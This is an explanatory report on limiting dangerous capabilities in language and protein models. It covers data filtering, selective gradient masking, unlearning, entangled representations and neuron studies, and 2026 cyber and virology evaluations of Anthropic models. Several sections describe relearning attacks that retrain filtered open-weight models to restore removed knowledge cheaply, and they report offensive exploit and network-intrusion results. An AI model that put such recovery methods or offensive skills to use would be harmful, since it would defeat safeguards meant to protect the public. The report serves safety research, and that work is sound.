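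A developer would therefore want the model to decline medical questions, but earlier studies gave reason to doubt that this would work. They had found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

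Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easy for the token-filtered model because it only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. If so, the model should be worse at telling apart topics within the unfamiliar material, and they found evidence of this. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medical text from other text almost as well as usual, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. *Mark, Don't Erase* also has results suggesting that a filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject but may have trouble refusing only the dangerous part.

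When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text, but this made the models worse at everything.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the technique from Shilov and colleagues that beat filtering on the retain-forget curve, is designed to cope with bad labels. It belongs to a family of methods called gradient routing, which control the parameters that each training example can change. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM worked like this:

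1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block.
2. Sort the articles into three groups: those labelled as biology, a tenth of the others to serve as definite non-biology, and the rest, which count as unlabelled.
3. On a biology article, work out the usual change to every parameter, but apply it only to the reserved ones.
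4. On a definite non-biology article, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
5. On an unlabelled article, train as normal.
6. When training ends, set the reserved parameters to zero.

For example, suppose a model has one ordinary parameter and one reserved parameter, and training on a biology article would normally change them by (0.3, −0.2). Step 3 turns this into (0, −0.2), so the article changes only the reserved parameter.

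Step 5 makes the method tolerant of mislabelled data. Some unlabelled articles contain biology, but the reserved parameters already handle biology, so training on these articles mostly changes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the forget domain and they knew the true label of every story. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had "leaked" into the rest of the model. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

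The 6% slowdown on general knowledge is an average, and the slowdown is much larger in subjects close to the forget domain. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to match each result on Wikipedia. A high figure is desirable only for biology, which is the forget domain.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
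| Filter out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out the neighbouring subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge, since they used the same computation on fewer subjects. SGTM left the model knowing about as much biology as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the computation, compared with a twentieth for the simple filter, but it did far more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A developer would therefore do better with the simple filter unless the biology it leaves behind is unacceptable, in which case SGTM would be preferable to the stricter filter, which removed less biology and did more damage to neighbouring subjects.

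Another advantage of this approach is that one training run can produce two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without. The version of SGTM with the best trade-off between removing biology and retaining other knowledge is poorly suited to this, because even before the deletion it performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30%, but the deletion then removed less biology. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a set of modules, one for each dangerous subject, that a developer can switch on or off. They report that one such model can replace several separately filtered ones, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls ordinary filtering a "blunt instrument" because each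 combination of subjects needs its own training run. Anthropic had not used the method in any production model when it published the results in July 2026.

### Biological models without virus data

Developers of specialised biological models have already released versions trained on filtered data. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences much as an ordinary language model learns from text, and biologists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, which works on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Both models did worse on tasks related to the missing viruses, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

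Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of exclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained matched models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared their predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. The largest filtered models were also slightly better than the unfiltered ones at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

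Few results in this field come closer to a clean separation, but the loss in performance varied widely around the average. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the family that includes influenza, the largest model lost almost nothing: the correlation between its predictions and the laboratory results fell by only 0.018. A developer worried about pandemic flu would have gained very little from this filter, at least on this test. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, and that nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

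Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained. Still, a user with an innocent purpose could restore part of the ability that filtering had removed.

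A filtered model can also distinguish the kind of material it was trained on from the kind that was removed. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell viral proteins from cellular ones using the internal representations of ESM3-open, which was trained without viral sequences. The representations of viral proteins were separate from those of proteins that the model predicted well. This resembles Rathi and Radford's explanation of why their filtered models were easy to train to refuse.

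### Relearning the missing material

An attacker with a model's parameters can train it on the missing subject, but this takes more training after filtering than after unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model unlearned with RMU relearned biology after 13 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the simple filter and 92 million for both SGTM and the strict filter. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology, so undoing either filter or SGTM took more than 60% of that amount. Rathi and Radford's largest token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, although their document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

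These attacks are inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about $50, and they restored their own largest protein model for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle to attacking much larger models.

For language models, O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. Their attack used a ready-made collection of papers, whereas assembling dangerous material would take money and expertise. For protein models, most of the relevant sequences are already public. The *Science* article that *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* summarises proposes restricting access to the most sensitive new virus data, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how severe a disease it causes. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this kind of control.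 Their model mostly needed data from a viral family to perform well on it, and filtering out some families had little effect on its performance on the others.

### How far the results carry over

In the experiments, removing the chosen dangerous subjects did almost no harm to the rest of the model, but there are several reasons to expect a worse trade-off in a frontier model.

The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues' scored about 45% on MMLU, only 20 points above chance. Models that weak have little reasoning ability to lose, so the experiment couldn't show whether filtering harms reasoning. The trends with size are encouraging, since Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that filtering removes relatively more from larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples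 the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues, who have a similar worry, cite research on data poisoning in which the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, the filter for a larger training set must miss a smaller share of the dangerous documents.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. Such failures are also expensive to correct, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and then has to start again.

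The forget domains were stand-ins for the real targets and were probably easier to filter, since medicine and biology are large subjects with distinctive vocabularies. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but has failed for some narrower scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering therefore seems to work best when it removes the most useful knowledge along with the dangerous part, which is a problem for anyone who wants a general model. The protein models are a partial exception. In the 650-million-parameter version, excluding only the viruses that infect humans (about 0.1% of the sequences) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives.

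Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour or skills. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can develop from almost any text. Reasoning skills may also be hard to filter out. A model learns to debug programs from millions of harmless examples, and finding a security flaw takes much the same skill, so removing material about hacking may not remove the ability. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for this reason, and none of the three language-model experiments tried to remove a skill of that kind.

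These studies report almost no loss of general capability partly because of how they define it. Rathi and Radford treated medical knowledge as something to remove, so they counted a model's failure on the medical licensing exam as a success. But people often bring medical questions to general-purpose models, and a model that can't answer them is less general in the ordinary sense. Rathi and Radford chose medicine only as a stand-in for dangerous material, and the loss would be much smaller if a developer could remove only weapons-related virology. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to this, but their blocklist still caught millions of pages that were probably harmless.

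Legitimate users could recover some of the loss by supplying the missing material themselves. Because of the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in their filtered models, a virologist could paste in a paper and get useful help with it. That help is unlikely to be as good as help from a model trained on virology. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even retraining a finished model on a subject may work less well than including the subject from the start.

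## Whether harmful and useful knowledge share the same representations

Unlearning and data filtering both tend to do their worst damage close to the subject they are meant to remove. A common explanation is entanglement, which leads to a general argument against restricting what a model knows:

1. A network handles related subjects with partly the same internal structure.
2. Changing that structure damages both subjects.
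3. The harmful and useful sides of a dual-use field are closely related.
4. Removing the harmful side therefore makes the model worse at useful work, and so less general.

The argument applies to restrictions that change the network itself, such as unlearning, and not to misuse classifiers. Data filtering doesn't damage shared structure, because the model never learned the filtered subject, though the removed documents might also have taught it something useful. The argument also doesn't establish how much structure two subjects share, and if they share only a little, its conclusion is true but unimportant.

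### How concepts overlap inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually treat a concept as a direction in the space of a token's activations. With two numbers per token, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important concepts when the concepts often occurred together, but when each concept was rare, they stored more of them in overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

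A network can represent five concepts, A to E, as arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a pentagon. It checks whether a concept is present by taking the dot product of its current numbers with that concept's arrow. If only A is present, A reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. The network can ignore any reading below 0.5 and get the right answer. But if A and C occur together, each reads only 0.19, while B, which is absent, reads 0.62. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and a network can tolerate it if such pairs are rare.

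If a developer deletes everything along one concept's direction, a second concept whose direction has cosine c with the first loses c² of its squared length. In a small language model that represents each token with 1,024 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the loss is about 0.1%. Deleting 100 random directions would remove about a tenth of every other concept's squared length. Two related concepts might have a cosine of 0.8, in which case deleting one would remove 64% of the other's squared length.

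The damage from unlearning is concentrated on material close to the forget set. If concepts overlapped only because the network was short of space, unlearning would do a little damage to everything. To limit the damage, *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes training more often on the harmless examples closest to the forget set during unlearning. This may not suit every subject, since Li and colleagues had trouble when they used harmless biology texts in this way.

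### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

This pattern fits the entanglement argument, but performance on nearby subjects may also drop for other reasons. Earlier experiments kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method, so they couldn't isolate the effect of entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied the model while keeping the data and methods fixed.

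Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget domain was biology, about 3.7% of the text. The models differed only in how much of their training used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which steers what a model learns from biology articles into a few reserved parameters. One model had none, and the others used it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they never deleted the reserved parameters, because they used SGTM only to produce models that mixed biology with other subjects to different degrees.

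To measure the mixing, they ran test passages through each model, averaged the final layer's activations over each passage and scaled the result to length 1. Each passage became a point and each domain a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
- Maximum mean discrepancy is a general statistical measure of how much two distributions differ.
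- The sliced Wasserstein distance is, roughly, how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other.

On all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as SGTM took up more of the training. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into a mixed group and a separated group. Biology also moved away from its neighbours (medicine, chemistry and environment), about two-thirds as much as from everything else. As a check, Wybitul and colleagues measured the distance between those neighbours and the remaining subjects, which SGTM wasn't meant to affect. That distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

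They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at biology and better at other subjects, concentrating on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains the model on the other subjects while pushing its parameters away from their original values. It uses no biology text and relies on the model losing whatever the training doesn't reinforce. RMU scrambles the model's activations for text on the forget domain.

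Wybitul and colleagues ran each method five times at each of four to six settings. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The table shows how much greater the damage was to the ordinary model than to the separated ones.

| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
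|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly more, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

RMU did very little damage to unrelated subjects in any of the models, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization, so a fourfold reduction makes little difference. The model with 20% SGTM was also an exception to the pattern, since it did about as well under RMU as the separated models.

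The results for neighbouring subjects matter most for dual-use knowledge, but they are weaker. These subjects are also the hardest to protect, because they are closest to biology and none of the methods used them in training. Wybitul and colleagues could not detect an order among the models on these subjects. They think RMU's damage was too small to reveal one, so they don't conclude that no order exists.

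Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. It may have changed where biology knowledge is stored, because it is designed to concentrate that knowledge in a few parameters, and they treat location as a separate influence on unlearning. The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew at the start. Shilov and colleagues' best version of SGTM left a model far behind on biology even before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may be easier to achieve in a model that never learned the subject well.

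Even with these doubts, this is the most direct evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. It also weakens the general argument, because entanglement depended partly on how the developer trained the model. All six models read the same encyclopedia, so biology was equally related to medicine in each of them, yet removing biology did up to four times as much damage in some models as in others. A poor retain-forget curve for one model is therefore weak evidence that the subject can't be removed cleanly from any model. Kale and Harris's results support this, since a concept that separated well in one of their models could separate badly in another.

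This would be hard to use in practice, however. A developer would need to choose the dangerous subjects and label the relevant text before training. It could then filter out that text, or delete the reserved parameters as Shilov and colleagues did, without a separate unlearning method.

### When connections make knowledge easier to remove

Step 2 of the argument concerns structure shared between the knowledge a developer wants to remove and the knowledge it wants to keep. The facts to be removed can also share structure with each other, which may help the developer. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They use "entanglement" to mean how often the people and things in a prompt appear alongside others in the source text, which is different from the sharing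 described here.

Before unlearning, the models recalled better-connected facts more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33) after an unlearning method that trains the model to give generic continuations. After gradient ascent it was negative (−0.14 to −0.25), meaning that the models now recalled better-connected facts less often. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent damages these facts repeatedly because they share parameters with many others in the forget set.

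They also reworded some prompts to name more of the connected people or things without changing the question. With the new wording, recall rose from 11% to 69% after the first method but fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Extra clues in the new wording could explain the rise, but not the fall. If Shah and colleagues are right, gradient ascent would work well on a dangerous subject whose facts are tightly connected to each other but only loosely to anything useful, though virology probably doesn't fit that description.

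### What single neurons do

A neuron in a language model is one unit in a feed-forward block. When it activates, it adds a fixed pattern to the token's list of numbers. Researchers long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, suggested that unrelated subjects might be mixed together throughout a network.

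Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool many researchers had used instead. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

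In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They agree that most neurons have a single dominant role but accept that some mix several. The same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported work at Anthropic in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

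If these findings hold up, removing a dangerous subject need not do much harm to distant ones, which fits the small drops in overall MMLU scores after unlearning. For closely related subjects, such as virology and vaccine design, the findings if anything strengthen the case for entanglement. According to Cammarata, a neuron's weaker activations mostly concern related material. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron for a dangerous virus might likewise respond weakly to harmless relatives of that virus, although this is a guess.

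Larger models may keep related subjects further apart. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models change with size in the same way, that could partly explain why RMU separated harmful from benign uses better in Kale and Harris's larger Qwen models.

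A neuron with a single function can still be used in several subjects. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings: when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is the John credited with writing one of the Gospels. Switching it off to make the model worse at hacking could also make it worse at the New Testament. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

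A developer who wanted to remove a subject from a model neuron by neuron would probably have to change a great many neurons, because models use many of them to process each token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replies that this leaves out a group of neurons that is always on. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 38% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000.

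Even if neurons are clean, representations can overlap elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects overlap in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, because a model has more need to save space there. In the one-layer model discussed in a Transformer Circuits Thread article, concepts overlap in the neurons too, but less densely than in the residual stream. Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement in the residual stream, where RMU also acts, so the studies of neurons don't contradict their result.

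Studying neurons may also help explain why some unlearning methods do so little damage to neighbouring subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models trained to forget the material behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A method that leaves the shared structure in place is unlikely to do much damage to neighbouring subjects, so low damage isn't good evidence that two subjects are stored separately.

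### Shared storage and shared content

The two facts about "John" are unrelated, but the model uses the same neuron for both. This is shared storage, and a different training method could in principle separate the facts. Harmful and useful tasks can also share content, meaning they need the same fact. In that case, no rearrangement of the network can separate the tasks.

Some knowledge is both harmful and useful, such as the location of a flaw in Linux, which attackers and maintainers both need. Even if a network stored the location twice, once for defensive questions and once for offensive ones, deleting the offensive copy wouldn't help, because an attacker could ask a defensive question.

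The word "entangled" can refer to either problem. Shilov and colleagues write that many concepts are "entangled between harmful and beneficial use cases", meaning that the same concept has both uses. That would be true however a network stored the concept, and SGTM deals only with storage.

Wybitul and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much each kind of sharing contributes. Weighted gradient ascent did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environment as to the separated models'. All six models were tested on the same articles, so shared content can't explain the difference. On the face of it, at least three-quarters of the damage to the ordinary model was avoidable, and shared content caused at most the remaining quarter. This estimate comes from one method and one level of forgetting, and it assumes the separated models didn't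 start with much less biology to lose. The neighbouring subjects were also very broad. Most chemistry articles don't depend on biology, whereas vaccine design relies heavily on virology.

Restriction can still work when harmful and useful projects share knowledge, because a harmful project usually needs several pieces of knowledge and a developer may have to remove only one. Suppose an attack needs ten facts and vaccine research needs nine of them. Removing the tenth would leave the model unable to supply everything the attack needs, without affecting vaccine research. This works only if the attacker can't find the tenth fact elsewhere and the model can't work it out from the other nine. The second condition becomes harder to meet as models get better at reasoning. If vaccine research needs all ten facts, removing any of them hinders it.

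For subjects such as fraud and disinformation, the overlap in content between harmful and useful knowledge seems far from complete. The Llama model that Kale and Harris trained only on benign texts was helpful but evidently didn't learn the harmful uses of the same concepts. It had only 8 billion parameters, though, and a stronger model might infer more.

The usual unlearning tests use separate questions for the forget and retain domains, so they are poorly suited to finding content the two share. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites an argument that this split can overstate progress, since a realistic question may need both kinds of knowledge. For example, a model could pass both parts of the test and still be unable to help a doctor treating an unusual infection, who may have to combine ordinary medicine with facts about a dangerous virus.

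## Dangerous skills that arise without targeted training

A developer worried about hacking can choose not to train the model to hack, which is simpler than unlearning or data filtering. This works only if a model needs targeted training to learn hacking. If the skill comes with general programming ability, the developer can't leave it out without making the model worse at programming.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 provide a rough natural experiment. Between April and September, the company introduced models with widely different hacking skills, and it tried two ways of limiting those skills in some of them.

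### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that produced 181 working exploits in the Firefox test. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities, and largely for this reason offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026). Its cyber skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

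Outside tests confirmed the skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which require it to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any challenge at that level. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

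Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version a month later. That version completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

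Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. With that budget, they might have found many of the same flaws using an older model. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

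Soon after the announcement, Beren Millidge argued in a blog post that Anthropic had probably trained the model on hacking directly. He has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative. He points out that hacking suits reinforcement learning because it is much easier to check that an attack worked than to devise one, and because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic could also have reused the test environments from its own safety evaluations. The model improved enormously in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas, and Millidge thinks that a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

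If hacking skill is a by-product of coding and reasoning, every developer that improves those abilities will also produce models that can hack. If it needs direct training, a developer can avoid it by not training for it, although others could still train their own models to hack. Millidge expected that existing open-weight models could reach a similar level with similar training, probably within a year.

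Uneven gains are weaker evidence of direct training than they seem, because a modest general improvement can sharply increase the number of working exploits. An exploit fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete about 35%. An observer who counted only finished exploits would see a twelvefold increase and might well suspect direct training.

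Evidence from a second company's model also suggests that these skills come from general ability. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as the first version of Mythos Preview it tested. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. But OpenAI may have given GPT-5.5 some cyber training, so this result doesn't rule out Millidge's explanation.

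### Selective reduction in Opus 4.7

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. During training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, ITPro reports, meaning it tried to make the model worse at hacking without making it worse at anything else.

The results are consistent with success, since general skills improved while cyber ability stayed about the same. The Decoder describes a big improvement in coding over Opus 4.6, significant gains in biomolecular reasoning, and a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a document reasoning test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), judged the model's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

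The comparison lacks a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. That version might also have scored about the same as Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.7 was well behind Mythos Preview in general ability and may not have been good enough to complete many exploits anyway. The scores also don't show whether the reduction made the model worse at ordinary programming. Comparing two models that differ only in the reduction would answer both questions, and Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could afford to train them.

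Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic held back training focused on cybersecurity with Opus 4.8, released in May. The model was weak at exploitation compared with the Mythos models. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that it was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. A developer could then reasonably have thought that leaving out the training was enough to keep a model weak at these skills.

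### Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The company again did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes any skill it has at them to general improvement. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is useful because they are about equally capable overall. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 161.3 on an index that combines many benchmarks, a difference well within the margin of error.

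Four of the tests in the Opus 5 system card have published scores for both models and for Opus 4.8:

- OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without any clues and then get as far as it can towards exploiting it.
- Firefox 147 gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser and asks for a working exploit. Each model made 250 attempts.
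- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides exploitation into 16 stages, so a model gets credit for partial progress. Each model made 410 attempts.
- CyScenarioBench, developed by Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages on a simulated network. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

Anthropic ran these tests with its misuse classifiers switched off, so the scores reflect the underlying models.

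| Test | Result measured | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Average stages reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
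| ExploitBench | Complete exploits, out of 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The ExploitBench averages come from runs in which an automatic message told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Without that message, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 stages.

Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws, but between 31% and 75% of the gap in producing complete exploits, depending on the test. On Firefox, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 60% of the attempts in which it made any progress, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

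The evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws comes almost entirely from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic also cites the partial scores on the Firefox test, but the model starts that test with the crashes already provided, so partial progress measures the early stages of exploitation.

That test may also be close to its ceiling. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a stronger successor to Mythos 5, found flaws in 78.7% of targets. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored within 1.3 points of each other, although their complete exploits on the same test rose from 4 to 13 to 17. If the remaining fifth of the targets are very hard or impossible, OSS-Fuzz can't show which model is best at finding flaws. Opus 5 may be further behind Mythos 5 in skill than it is in score.

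A fifth test, ExploitGym, has 869 real flaws, and Anthropic published the results only as a chart. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Opus 5 scored close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so small differences on this test are hard to trust.

AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it has access. Opus 5 completed the company attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to both Mythos models. On a newer network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. It didn't finish the industrial control simulation, where on average it got further than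 Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model that has finished it.

The results may differ because AISI's networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Getting through these networks may depend more on planning and persistence than on writing difficult exploits. Many real organisations have the same weaknesses, so a lag in exploit development may not protect them much.

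### Similar scores in biology but a different judgement

Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. On virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, versus 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.22 for the average human expert. On two longer tasks about planning virology work, it scored 0.80 and 0.87. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

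Two other tests came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. In the first, a model must work out from measurements why some RNA sequences score better than others, then design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the field's US job market. Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of them, and its typical design was better than Mythos 5's. In the second, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which modified versions of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapy, would assemble properly.

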